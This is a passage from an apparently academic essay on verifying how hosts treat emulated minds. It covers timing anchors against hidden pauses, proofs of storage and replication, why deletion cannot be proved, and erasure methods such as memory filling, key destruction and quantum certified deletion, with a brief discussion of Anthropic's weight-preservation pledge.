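The random number and the signature together make an anchor, which fixes the time of step n to within three seconds. Two anchors bound the average speed between them. Let the first anchor's number come out at time a₁ and its signature at a₂, and let the second anchor's times be b₁ and b₂. The clock time T between the two anchored steps must satisfy

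b₁ − a₂ ≤ T ≤ b₂ − a₁

If the emulation computes N steps between the anchors and each step covers d of subjective time, its average speed ratio r satisfies

N × d / (b₂ − a₁) ≤ r ≤ N × d / (b₁ − a₂)

The left side gives the slowest average speed that fits the record, and the right side gives the fastest.

These bounds hold even if the host delays messages, the attack that defeated Triad. The emulation still takes in a delayed random number after its release, and the witness still signs a delayed checkpoint after the step. Either delay widens the range, and a verifier can see this from the log.

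The verifier must trust that nobody gave the host the random number early and that the witness's clock is right. Combining numbers from several publishers and requiring several witnesses would reduce both risks. However, outsiders supply only the times. N comes from the software that counts the steps, so a host that broke into that software could report too few steps.

Anchors could also help the emulation. If the protected software showed it each signed time, the host could no longer convince it that the date was earlier than the latest one it had seen. The emulation still couldn't rule out that the actual date was much later, because the host could be holding back newer messages. Only someone outside can establish that a step happened no later than a certain time.

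### One hour with two possible histories

Suppose each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of subjective time, and an emulation computes 360 million steps between two anchors an hour apart. It has lived through

360,000,000 × 0.0001 seconds = 36,000 seconds = 10 hours

so its average speed ratio is 10. If each anchor takes three seconds from the random number to the signature, the bounds are 9.99 and 10.01.

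The host would produce the same record if it ran the emulation at a ratio of 20 for half an hour and then paused it for half an hour. If the emulation received the same inputs at the same steps, its memories would also be identical, but anyone who tried to talk to it during the pause would get no answer.

Anchors a minute apart would distinguish the two histories. At a steady ratio of 10, the log would show 6 million steps every minute. In the other case, it would show 12 million steps a minute for half an hour and then no anchors for the next half hour, because a paused emulation can't take in a random number. The first anchor after the pause would have almost the same step number as the last one before it.

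The host could still run the emulation at a ratio of 20 for the first half of every minute and pause it for the second half. In general, if the anchors are a time L apart, the average ratio is r and the fastest the hardware can go is R, the longest pause that could be hidden between two anchors is

L × (1 − r/R)

Closer anchors therefore expose shorter pauses, but network delay limits how close they can usefully be. If the software stops at each anchor until the signature arrives, the verifier knows which step the emulation had reached when the witness signed, but the emulation loses running time. If the software keeps computing while the message is in transit, the emulation loses no time, but the range is wider. The table uses an average ratio of 10, a maximum of 20 and a delay of three seconds, about the longest that Meiklejohn and colleagues found for witnesses in their simulations.

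| Time between anchors | Longest hidden pause | Running time lost if the software waits | Bounds on the ratio if it keeps computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0.08% | 9.99 to 10.01 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 5% | 9.5 to 10.5 |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 30% | 7.7 to 14.3 |

A faster network would shorten the waits. Fernandez and colleagues measured an average round trip of 143 milliseconds to a public time server. With that delay, an emulation that waited at an anchor every ten seconds would lose only 1.4 per cent of its running time.

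One-minute anchors seem a reasonable choice for most purposes. The software could request an anchor every minute but keep running if a request failed, stopping only when a lease of several hours ran out. Between anchors, it could use a protected counter such as Intel's or AMD's to record shorter pauses. The anchors could also be used to check the counter. If a host tampered with the counter's signal so that it ran 1 per cent fast, the counter would be 36 seconds ahead after an hour, far more than a three-second delay could explain.

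### What a gap can mean

Suppose a witness signs a checkpoint at 14:00 and the next random number the emulation takes in was generated at 16:00. The step number and the processor's counter narrow down what happened in between.

| What happened | Step number after the gap | Counter after the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The network failed and the emulation kept running on its lease | Higher | Two hours further on |
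| The host paused the virtual machine | Unchanged | Two hours further on |
| The power failed | Unchanged, or lower if the latest state was lost | Restarted |
| The host ran an unlogged copy elsewhere | Any of the above | Any of the above |

These readings show what happened to the machine, but not why. If a host unplugs a network cable or cuts the power on purpose, the log looks the same as it would after an accident, so investigators need evidence from elsewhere. A real power failure would probably have stopped other customers' machines in the same building, and the electricity company might have a record of it. One unexplained gap proves little, but a host whose network fails before every inspection deserves investigation.

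The last row of the table is the most serious. A copy made before enrolment, for example, adds nothing to the log. A host with enough spare hardware can run one without a gap, but pausing the original frees thousands of chips. When the host resumes the original from its state at 14:00, the original will remember nothing of what the copy went through.

A verifier can at least calculate the worst case for those chips. If they can run an emulation at 20 times real time, a two-hour gap could contain up to 40 unrecorded subjective hours. The workload certificates that Baker and colleagues propose could account for some of the gap by showing that the chips were doing other work.

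## Why survival is easier to prove than deletion

A paused emulation computes no steps, so its log gains no entries during the pause and can't show whether the host still has the person's state. In 2007, computer scientists solved the closely related problem of letting customers check that files stored on other people's servers are still there. Proving that a file has been deleted is much harder, and under ordinary conditions it is impossible.

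### Testing whether a host still has a file

A host can't prove that it still has a person's state just by sending a hash of it, because it could compute the hash once, delete the person and keep sending the same hash. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, describe a simple fix. Before handing over the file that holds the state, the verifier picks a secret key and computes a hash that depends on both the key and the file. To test the host later, the verifier reveals the key and asks for the matching hash, which the host can't have prepared in advance. But each key works only once, and the host has to read the whole file for every test.

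Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, test a random sample of the file instead:

1. The verifier divides the file into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each block. The host gets the blocks and the tags, and the verifier keeps only the key.
2. To test the host, the verifier names some blocks at random.
3. The host combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof. This is possible because anyone can merge the tags of two blocks into a valid tag for their sum.
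4. The verifier checks the proof with the key. A host that lacks any of the chosen blocks can't produce a valid proof except by guessing what was in them.

The challenge and the reply are each a little over 1,000 binary digits. If the host has lost a fraction p of the blocks and the verifier asks about c of them, the chance of catching the host is about

1 − (1 − p)^c

The longer journal version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a host that has lost 1 per cent of a file. A test of 460 blocks detects the loss more than 99 per cent of the time, and the number of blocks needed hardly depends on the size of the file. A one-petabyte emulation would contain 250 billion 4-kilobyte blocks, but the host would need to read only 460 of them, or less than 2 megabytes.

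Small losses are harder to catch. Suppose the host has lost one block in 10,000. If the blocks held a human brain's data and the loss were spread evenly, the data for 8.6 million neurons would be missing. A test of 460 blocks would catch the loss only 4.5 per cent of the time, though daily tests would have about a 99 per cent chance of catching it within 100 days. A test would almost never include a single missing block, yet Ateniese and colleagues point out that changing one bit may destroy an encrypted file.

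The remedy is to add redundant blocks before storage so the owner can rebuild missing ones. A host then has to destroy many blocks to do lasting harm, and random tests easily catch losses on that scale. The verifier also shuffles and encrypts the redundant blocks, so a malicious host can't tell which few to destroy together. With reasonable settings, this cuts the chance of undetected damage from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

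Juels and Kaliski use the same kind of redundancy but a different test. They encrypt the file and hide random blocks in it, called sentinels, which look like the other encrypted blocks. The verifier asks for the sentinels at certain positions. If the host has lost a fifth of the file, it has probably lost about a fifth of the sentinels, and a test of 50 sentinels would miss the loss about once in 70,000 times. The file grows by about 15 per cent. Asking for a sentinel reveals its position to the host, so the verifier has to decide in advance how many tests to allow for.

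The attested logging software could compute the tags when it pauses an emulated person, so the host never learns the tagging key. One version of the scheme by Ateniese and colleagues lets anybody run the test, including relatives. Each set of tags fits only one state, but a running emulation changes state at every step, so the test suits paused emulations and backups better than running ones.

A host that passes a test for a stored file can reach that file, but may be fetching it from another company's disks. Juels and Kaliski note that the host can also still refuse to hand the file over. If the file is encrypted, testing its blocks would not reveal that the host had lost the key. Juels and Kaliski mention a scheme by Shah and colleagues in which an auditor tests for the encrypted file and the key separately. An emulation's representative would need both tests.

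### Stored, running, and running without a break

A host might claim that it stores emulation A's state, that an instance of A is running, or that this instance has run without a break. Storage tests support only the first claim. Nobody appears to have published a way to prove the other two for a mind, so the methods here are inferences from the tools in earlier sections.

Conversation is poor evidence that A is running. If a woman calls her emulated father and asks about a childhood holiday, the host relays the answer, which could have come from a language model trained on recordings of him or from a copy the host forked from him last year. The copy would remember the holiday just as well, so no question about events before the fork could expose it.

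The anchors described earlier are better evidence, because the attested software has to feed a fresh random number into A itself. A verifier who did not trust the chip could rerun the steps, but this would require a copy of A and, if Duplication is true, would repeat A's experiences.

A single anchor shows only that A was running at that moment. A host could keep A paused all week and start the saved state for ten minutes every Sunday, when the daughter calls. The verifier could detect this from the step count. If each step covers a millisecond, A should compute 604.8 million steps in a week at ordinary speed, but ten minutes produces only 600,000. A more careful host would speed A up before the call to reach the right total, so the verifier needs frequent anchors throughout the week.

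"Without a break" can also mean that each state follows from the one before, with no return to an older save. An emulation paused for a year has an unbroken chain of states but a gap in time. One that the host rewound on Tuesday may be missing its memory of Monday, even if it has no noticeable gap in time. Anchors expose gaps in time, but detecting a rewind requires a log that links each state to the one before.

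Storage claims have a similar weakness, because an ordinary storage test covers only the moment of the challenge. In *PoRt*, Rabaninejad, Liu and Michalas (2023) have the server produce a sequence of proofs and merge them into one short proof covering a longer period. Moran and Orlov propose "proofs of space-time", meant to show that a host has kept data over a period.

When the stored file is a person, a gap in storage matters because someone else could have run that person during the gap. Suppose a host passes a storage test in January, can't answer one in February and passes again in March. The file must have existed somewhere in February, since nobody could rebuild a petabyte of memories from nothing, so if the host didn't have it, someone else did.

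### One stored copy posing as several

A family might pay a host to keep three backups of a paused emulation. Ordinary storage tests can't show that the host keeps all three. *MR-PDP* (Curtmola, Khan and colleagues, 2008) warns that servers can collude to appear to hold many copies when they hold only one. Each server passes its own test by getting the blocks from the one that has them. *Decentralized Data Archival* (Shi, Silver and Mu) describes the same problem in systems that pay people to store data, where someone with one copy could pose as any number of participants and collect a payment for each.

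Benet, Dalrymple and Greco (2017), in *Proof of Replication*, introduced a test meant to stop this. Fisch, Bonneau and colleagues, in *Scaling Proof-of-Replication for Filecoin Mining*, give a basic version that makes every copy different and slow to produce. For block d number i of the replica with a given label, the host stores

R = Enc(d ⊕ H(label, i))

Here H is a hash, ⊕ reversibly mixes two strings of bits, and Enc is an encoding that is slow to compute but quick to undo. Adding processors doesn't speed up encoding a single block. The verifier asks for random blocks of replica 2 and accepts only prompt answers. If the host kept only replica 1, it would have to decode the block, mix in replica 2's label and encode it again, and the answer would arrive too late.

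In one setting, each block takes ten minutes to encode and the verifier checks every five minutes. The drawback is that even honest hosts have to do this slow encoding once. Fisch and colleagues calculate that encoding a one-gigabyte file in small blocks would take over 13 days on a machine that can encode only a limited number of blocks in parallel. At that rate, a one-petabyte emulation would take about 36,000 years. Fisch and colleagues reduce the time by making each block's encoding depend on other blocks, which allows a much shorter delay per block. *Proofs of Replicated Storage Without Timing Assumptions* (Damgård, Ganesh and Orlandi, 2018) presents a method that does not depend on how fast the host answers.

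A host can pass a proof of replication even if its replicas aren't independent. Suppose a host storing three replicas uses the first 256 bits of its stored data as a key and encrypts everything else with it. The host can decrypt the data at any moment, so it still passes every test. But if those 256 bits are lost, all three replicas are lost too. Fisch (2018), in *PoReps*, therefore says that such proofs "fundamentally cannot guarantee" redundant storage. Fisch instead assumes that hosts cheat only when it saves them a worthwhile amount, and encrypting the replicas this way saves nothing.

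Fisch and colleagues also note that all the replicas may be on one disk. They suggest timing the answers to check that two servers are in different places. Light takes 6.7 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. If two machines that far apart each answer a nearby verifier within 5 milliseconds, neither can have fetched its data from the other. The family would then know that one fire could not destroy both backups.

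### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's pledge to keep model weights, which the company set out in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). The pledge covers all the models Anthropic has released publicly and every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, and it lasts at least as long as the company. One of Anthropic's reasons, which it called the most speculative, was that models might have preferences or experiences that retirement could affect.

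Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of Anthropic's website can still talk to the model, and developers can request access. Anthropic does not promise this access for every model.

Neither announcement describes a way for outsiders to check that the weights still exist. A subscriber can ask Opus 3 questions and see whether the answers sound right. A researcher who saved thousands of answers before the retirement could check more reliably by comparing them with new ones, because a substitute would have to match Opus 3's habits and mistakes across all of them. When the public can't reach a retired model, outsiders have to rely on the company's statement that it kept the weights.

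A storage test would take few resources, since the weights of even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. But an auditor would also need to know that the tagged file was the model and not random numbers. One solution would be to compute the tags before retirement, run the tagged file in front of the auditor, and compare its answers with those the public was getting. If Anthropic had instead promised to delete every copy of Opus 3, no similar test could have confirmed that it had done so.

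### The argument against proving deletion

Suppose a court orders a host to delete an emulation, and a verifier wants proof that no copy remains. The argument that the host can't supply it has three premises:

1. The host can read and copy the state, along with any key needed to use it.
2. The host has storage that the verifier can't see.
3. The verifier's only evidence is what the host sends.

On any ordinary computer, copying an emulation's file leaves the file unchanged, so examining the original can't reveal whether anyone has copied it. The host also needs only one opportunity to make a copy, which may have come years before the court's order.

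The host could easily hide a copy on a rack of disk drives in another building or country. The problem is worse for today's AI models, because a terabyte fits on a portable drive.

According to Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*, existing deletion programs respond to a user's command with a single bit meaning success or failure. When someone deletes a file in Windows, the system reports success after removing only the link to the file, and the contents stay on the disk. A host could send the verifier something more impressive, such as a film of its staff shredding disks, but the film would show only what happened to those disks.

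Now compare two hosts. The honest host deletes the emulation and answers the verifier's questions. The cheating host first copies the emulation to hidden storage, then does exactly what the honest host does. It runs the same deletion program on the same machine and sends the same messages at the same times. Whatever test the verifier uses, therefore,

P(pass | deleted) = P(pass | copied first, then deleted)

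A cheating host can do anything an honest host can, so a careful cheat passes any test that every honest host passes. Likewise, a test that fails careful cheats 90 per cent of the time also fails honest hosts 90 per cent of the time. Harder questions, random challenges and faster computers make no difference.

The result also shows what a verifier should believe after a successful test. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the host kept a copy become

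new odds = old odds × P(pass | kept a copy) / P(pass | deleted)

A host that secretly keeps a copy and cheats carefully is as likely to produce a passing proof of deletion as an honest host. A verifier who thought there was a one in four chance of such cheating should therefore still think so after seeing the proof. A clumsy cheat might fail, so a pass is some evidence against clumsy cheating. The verifier may also have good reasons to trust a particular host, such as an honest record or the lack of any motive to keep the copy. Those reasons affect the verifier's estimate from before the proof.

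Cryptographers treat this result as elementary. Broadbent and Islam state it at the start of *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019). Coiteux-Roy and Wolf write in *Proving Erasure* (2019) that a server can't prove it never made a secret backup. Kundu and Tan explain in *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) that a certificate for ordinary data can show at most that the holder deleted one copy.

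Definitions of proper deletion have the same limit. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan's definition requires that a company's memory after a deletion look just as it would if the user had never sent any data. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, loosen this so that the company may keep what it learned about the user from other people. They say that both definitions have to assume an honest company unless the data is in a quantum memory. They also suggest that companies could publish their code and let auditors run experiments on it. This could expose a careless host whose software leaves parts of an emulation in a backup or an index, but not a host that secretly runs different code.

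This problem also hurts honest hosts. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett argues that a government that wanted to get rid of a dangerous AI model might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. Similarly, a host that deleted an emulation would lose a worker it could have run again, yet look no better to its customers than a host that kept a copy and lied about it.

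A false claim of deletion can still be exposed, because one surviving copy refutes it. Hao and colleagues use this in a device that signs a statement that it has deleted a particular key. If the key ever turns up, anyone can use the signature as evidence against the device's maker. A similar statement for an emulation would make it risky to sell a hidden copy or put it to work where others might recognise it, but would do little to stop a host from running the copy in private.

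### "At least" and "at most"

Messages from a host can prove that it has at least a certain amount of data, but never that it has at most a certain amount. A host with five copies of an emulation can leave three alone and send any message that a host with two could send, so no message can rule out the extra copies. Deletion is the extreme case, because proving it means ruling out every copy. A storage test can prove survival, because a host with no copy doesn't have the blocks it needs to pass.

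The same reasoning applies to running an emulation. The table shows what a host could prove about emulation A if all three premises held.

| The host's claim | What the claim requires | Can messages prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I still have A's state" | At least one stored state | Yes |
| "I keep three backups of A" | At least three independent stored states | Only that the host uses enough space for three |
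| "A lived through a full day" | At least 24 subjective hours of steps | Yes, if the verifier can rerun samples of them |
| "A never ran faster than ordinary speed" | At most one subjective hour per clock hour | No |
| "A was paused all night" | No steps on any machine | No |
| "I have never forked A" | At most one instance | No |
| "I deleted A" | No stored states | No |

Not every "at least" claim can be proved. Messages can prove that a host is using at least a certain amount of storage, but they can't prove that three backups wouldn't all fail together, because that depends on how the host arranges them.

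Most of the abuses that a log is meant to expose involve too much of something: an extra copy, a faster run or a surviving state. A host accused of abandoning an emulation could clear itself by passing a storage test, but nothing a host could send would disprove an accusation that it was secretly running a thousand copies. Even the upper bound on speed from the previous section relies on software that the host can't alter. Christiano's single-timeline device avoids this problem in the same way, by taking part of the process out of the host's control.

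### Does trusted hardware refute the argument?

Enclaves are a possible counterexample. If an emulation's key has never left a tamper-resistant chip, and the chip signs a statement that it has erased the key, the verifier seems to have proof of deletion, because the host can't run any encrypted copies it still has.

The objection is right about the chip. If the chip keeps the key from the host, the host can no longer make a copy it could use, so the premise about copying is false. But the argument is still valid, because its conclusion would follow if all three premises were true.

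Broadbent and Islam compare deletion to returning a locked safe. If Bob returns Alice's safe and has never had the safe and its key at the same time, Alice knows that he can't read what was inside. The return proves this because Bob can't copy the safe. He can copy an encrypted emulation, so Alice has to rely on his never getting the key.

Other methods also depend on one of the three premises being false, and each is only as reliable as the case against that premise. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) uses quantum states, which in general cannot be copied. Filling a device's whole memory with new data leaves no room for the old data, and inspectors who search a building give the verifier evidence that doesn't come from the host.

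Even with trusted hardware, survival is easier to prove than deletion, because proof of survival concerns only the present, while proof of deletion depends on the emulation's whole history. A host that passes a storage test today has access to the state today, whatever it did last year, and the test needs no trusted chip in the host's building. Suppose a laboratory scanned someone in 2050, enrolled the emulation in 2051 and erased its key in 2060. To accept that the emulation was deleted, a verifier would have to trust the laboratory for the first year and the chip for the other nine. If the host could read the state for even a few days in that decade, it could have made a copy, and the chip's signed statement that the key was erased would still be genuine.

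## What can count as evidence that a copy is gone

A verifier can get evidence of deletion only if the host has no hidden storage, can't make a usable copy, or lets inspectors see its machines. Computer scientists have studied storage limits as a way to clean infected devices, and unreadable or uncopyable data as a way to protect cloud customers. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on anything like an emulation, so we can only infer from each method's published guarantees what it would show about one.

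### When an honest host fails to erase

Deletion can fail even when the host tries to do it properly. Reardon, Basin and Capkun (2013), in *SoK: Secure Data Deletion*, explain that flash drives can't overwrite data in place. The drive's controller writes the new data somewhere else, so a program that tries to overwrite an emulation's file may leave the old version intact. Some drives have a built-in command for erasing everything, but researchers who tested it found cases where the drive reported success but the whole file system was still available.

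Experts disagree about whether overwriting a magnetic disk reliably destroys its data. Hao and colleagues cite an older conclusion that no number of overwrites is enough, because special microscopes might detect traces of the earlier data. Reardon and colleagues cite later research that failed to recover overwritten data from modern drives. The later research is the better guide to current equipment, though it can't rule out recovery with better microscopes. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, requires only that access to the data be "infeasible for a given level of effort", which avoids the dispute. A log entry for a deletion should also give the method used and how much recovery effort it would withstand.

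### Filling a device with random data

If a device can hold only a fixed amount of data, a verifier can force out the old data by filling the device with new data. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), turned this into a simple protocol:

1. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as it has writable memory.
2. The device stores them all, overwriting everything else.
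3. The device sends them back, and the verifier checks that they match.

Suppose the device has n bits of memory and secretly keeps k bits of an emulation. That leaves only n − k bits of space for the n-bit random string, and random bits can't be compressed, so the device's chance of returning the whole string correctly is at most 2^−k. A device that kept 100 bits would pass less than once in 10^30 attempts. The verifier has to supply the random bits, because a device that generated them from a short seed could store the seed, recompute any bit on request and use the remaining space for the emulation.

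The reply proves only that the device holds at least n random bits. The verifier can conclude that the device holds nothing else only if it knows from another source that the device has exactly n bits of memory.

Perito and Tsudik assume that the attacker can't alter the hardware. This is reasonable for their intended attacker, a virus on a small sensor, but an emulation's host can plug in a larger disk. The verifier would have to supply the device or take it apart to look for extra memory.

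At 10 gigabytes a second, filling a petabyte of storage with random data and sending it all back would take more than two days. Perito and Tsudik shorten the reply to a keyed hash of the data. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device can't hash the earlier parts as they arrive and then discard them.

Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2011), in *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions*, avoid sending so much data in the first place. They describe functions that have a short description but need a large amount of memory to compute. The verifier can send a short seed, from which the device computes a long series of labels:

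label(v) = H(seed, v, the earlier labels that v depends on)

The security proof treats each label in memory as a pebble on a diagram of these dependencies. The device can put a pebble on a point only if every point it depends on already has one, and it can remove pebbles to free memory. On a suitable diagram, the device can't reach the end with too few pebbles, so it couldn't finish the computation if it had reserved space for an emulation.

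But doubling the memory quadruples the work. The largest memory in the tests described below was 8 kilobytes. A petabyte is 125 billion times as large, so it would need more than 10^22 times the work. Karvelas and Kiayias later found a version in which the work grows much more slowly, but it guarantees the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory, so the emulation could stay in the rest.

### Keeping a helper out of reach

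A device can pass the test in all these protocols without clearing its memory if it forwards the verifier's messages to another computer, which does the work and returns the answers. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test. One way to enforce this is to jam other radio signals, but Trujillo-Rasua (2019) notes in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some wireless bands.

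Trujillo-Rasua instead limits how close the helper can be to the verifier. Under standard assumptions, no erasure protocol works if the helper can be right next to the verifier. But for any distance greater than zero, some protocol works against helpers at least that far away.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) present three protocols of this kind in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* and prove how often a cheating device could pass. The device fills its memory with either random data from the verifier or labels computed from a seed. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen blocks and times each answer. An answer arrives too late if it comes from a distant helper or if the device has to recompute it.

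If the device has kept old data in a fraction f of its memory, the chance that r random questions all miss that part is about

(1 − f)^r

If a tenth of the memory were uncleared, 71 questions would all miss it about 0.06 per cent of the time. The proven bound is slightly weaker, at 0.1 per cent. Showing that 99 per cent of the memory is clear would take hundreds of questions.

The uncleared tenth matters a great deal if the secret is small. A tenth of 8 kilobytes can hold 25 encryption keys of 256 bits each, so this test could not show that a chip had erased an emulation's key.

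Distance limits also work poorly in a data centre. A disk drive needs several milliseconds to find a block, and light can travel 750 kilometres and back in five milliseconds. A verifier who gives the disk enough time to answer also gives a hidden machine in the next rack, or possibly in another city, enough time to answer instead.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three of the small processors used in cheap connected gadgets. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. The table gives the times for six of the protocols on the fastest device, each using its fastest hash function.

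| Protocol | Memory it guarantees to clear | Resists a distant helper | Time to clear 8 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | All | No | 23.2 seconds |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | All | No | 1.9 seconds |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | No | 1.3 seconds |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | 90% | Yes | 29.7 seconds |
| Bursuc and colleagues, labels | 90% | Yes | 8.7 seconds |
| Bursuc and colleagues, simpler labels | 90% | Yes | 7.2 seconds |

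Eight kilobytes is about half the data for one neuron in a simplified emulation. The tests also measured speed rather than security. Gil-Pons and colleagues cleared only a reserved block of memory, because clearing more risked overwriting the program running the test. They also say these protocols aren't designed to prevent forensic recovery of the old data.

A device that passed such a test without help would have no room left for an emulation, but the host could have copied the emulation to another machine before the test. The security proof by Bursuc and colleagues allows the distant helper unlimited memory, so the helper could hold the entire emulation throughout a successful test.

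The method would be more useful for clearing a machine at a known moment. Perito and Tsudik designed theirs for installing software. The verifier clears the device, then loads the new program knowing that nothing else is on it. A verifier could also clear a machine before it receives its first emulation, or after an emulation has moved away and the host wants to sell the machine.

### Destroying the key

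Erasing a key is much easier than erasing an emulation. If the emulation's state has only ever left protected memory in encrypted form, erasing the 256-bit key makes every copy unreadable, including copies that nobody can find. Hao and colleagues trace the idea to Boneh and Lipton's 1996 work on backups stored in many places.

The difficulty is then keeping the key where someone can reliably destroy it. Hao and colleagues find problems with three common choices. If the key is on the same disk as the data, a thief has to recover only a few bytes to get all the data back. A key derived from a password is easy to guess, because a typical password is only about as hard to guess as a random 20- to 30-bit number. A system called Vanish split keys among computers on a public network, where the pieces were supposed to disappear over time, but other researchers collected the pieces before they disappeared.

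Hao and colleagues therefore keep the key in a tamper-resistant chip, but they don't want users to have to trust the chip completely. Their "trust-but-verify" protocol uses a fixed public point G on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible on present computers.

1. The chip picks a secret number d and publishes D = d × G.
2. To encrypt a file, the chip picks another secret number u and stores U = u × G beside the file. It hashes S = d × U to get the file's encryption key, then erases u.
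3. To decrypt the file, the chip recomputes S from d and U.
4. In an audit, the chip reveals S for one file and proves that it used the same d as in D, without revealing d. The user can then derive the file's key and check every byte of the encryption.
5. To delete everything encrypted under D, the chip overwrites d and signs a statement that it has done so.

The audit guards against chips with a backdoor. Such a chip could compress a file before encrypting it and use the space saved to hide a copy of the file's key, encrypted with a second key that belongs to a spy agency. The encrypted file would be the normal length and would decrypt correctly, so an ordinary test would not detect the hidden copy.

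An audit also gives the user the key to the audited file. If the user is the host and the file is part of an emulation, the host can then read that part. A verifier should therefore audit dummy files that the chip can't distinguish from pieces of a real emulation.

The audit can't show that the chip has erased d, and the signed statement helps only if d turns up later. Hao and colleagues also say that the problem of checking whether a chip generates its random numbers properly is still largely unsolved. If the manufacturer could predict d, erasing it would achieve nothing. Hao and colleagues exclude the case of a user who keeps an unencrypted copy, because it "trivially breaks all cryptography-based data deletion methods".

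Hao and colleagues tested the protocol on a smart card, which took 0.73 seconds to delete a key and 10.8 seconds to answer an audit. The card could encrypt only 2 kilobytes at a time, so with an emulation it would have to protect the keys while enclaves encrypted the data. They consider such a chip useful as long as breaking into it costs far more than its data is worth. A skilled emulation that a host could copy without limit might be worth more than the cost of breaking into almost any chip.

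### Spare keys and broken ciphers

If only one chip holds the key, a fault in that chip destroys the emulation. A careful host would therefore keep spare keys, but would have to erase those as well. NIST (2025) says its final guidelines clarify when an organisation may rely on destroying keys that it manages outside the storage device.

Secret sharing eases this conflict. For example, it can split a key into five shares so that any three rebuild the key and any two reveal nothing about it. Suppose each share is held by a different trustee, who has a 1 per cent chance of failing to erase it, independently of the others. The key survives deletion only if at least three trustees fail, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. If each trustee instead held a complete copy of the key, the chance that at least one copy survived would be 4.9 per cent. Secret sharing tolerates the accidental loss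 of one or two shares, but it protects against accidents less well than five copies would, because losing any three shares destroys the key.

The trustees may not be independent, since a government could order all of them to keep their shares. An emulation that feared this might choose trustees in different countries.

Even if every key is gone, the encrypted state may remain on disks around the world. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf point out that someone can store an encrypted message until its encryption becomes obsolete. A host could truthfully log a deletion in 2060, and a mathematician who broke the encryption in 2090 could recover the copy. The protocol by Hao and colleagues is vulnerable to this because a large quantum computer could work out d from the published D. A design for emulations should use encryption that resists such a computer.

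Erasing the key also leaves everything about the person in the encrypted file, and the only obstacle to recovery is the time it would take to search for the key. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, and only the right one would turn the encrypted petabyte into a working brain rather than noise, so a search could identify it. If the key were random, used only once and as long as the state, a search could not identify the right state, because every possible state of that length would result from some key. But the host would then have to prove that it had erased a petabyte-long key.

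A mind that nobody can run or read for thousands of years is effectively dead for everyone who knew it. But an emulation that asked for deletion out of fear of a future owner might also want the encrypted copies overwritten. If only the key has been destroyed, the log should record "key destroyed" and name the cipher and any remaining encrypted copies the host knows about, so that readers can decide whether to call it deletion.

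### Data that nobody can copy

Storing the data in qubits, the quantum version of bits, can prevent the host from copying it. A qubit can store a 0 or a 1 in either of two ways, called the rectilinear and diagonal bases. Measuring a qubit in the basis used to write it gives the correct bit, but measuring it in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original.

Coiteux-Roy and Wolf use this to set traps. The user writes a message in the rectilinear basis and hides random bits among it in the diagonal basis, without telling the server which are which. To delete the message, the server measures every qubit in the diagonal basis and announces the results. This destroys the message but gives the correct value for every trap, which the user can check. If the server has already read the message, it has also measured the traps in the wrong basis, and each trap now has only a 50 per cent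 chance of giving the correct value.

If there are n traps and the server has read a fraction f of the qubits, its chance of passing is about

(1 − f/2)^n

With a million message bits and 1,000 traps, a server that reads 1 per cent of the qubits passes 0.7 per cent of the time. But a server that reads only 256 qubits, the length of an encryption key, passes 88 per cent of the time. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf acknowledge that their protocol can't reliably detect such small leaks.

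Broadbent and Islam solve this problem by writing random bits, rather than the message itself, into the qubits. Alice, the sender, writes some bits in each basis and masks her message with a hash of the rectilinear ones. Someone who learns only a few of those bits learns almost nothing about the hash, and so almost nothing about the message. Bob, the recipient, deletes the message by measuring every qubit in the diagonal basis and sending Alice the results as an ordinary string of bits.

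The proof relies on a version of the uncertainty principle. For n qubits,

uncertainty about the rectilinear bits + uncertainty about the diagonal bits ≥ n

If Bob's results match Alice's diagonal bits almost perfectly, the second uncertainty is close to zero. The first must then be close to n bits, so nobody can work out the rectilinear bits, even with the decryption key and unlimited computing power.

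The deletion guarantee covers only data that Bob hasn't yet been able to read. Broadbent and Islam note that if Bob has both the qubits and the key before he deletes, he can read the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a perfect proof of deletion.

Certified deletion can't help with a mind that a host can already read on an ordinary computer, because running the emulation requires its state in ordinary bits. The host can copy those bits, and no later measurement of qubits will affect the copy. The method could protect a paused emulation if an enclave encrypted the backup and the host never received the key. The host could then prove that it had deleted the backup, but the proof would not cover copies made while the emulation was running.

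A human-sized backup of one petabyte contains 8 × 10^15 bits, and earlier schemes need many qubits for each bit, a problem that *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) addresses. Encrypting the backup with an ordinary 256-bit key and putting only the key into qubits would require far fewer qubits, but someone who later broke the cipher could still read the backup. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) demonstrates certified deletion in a laboratory with photons, but a backup would need qubits that last for years.

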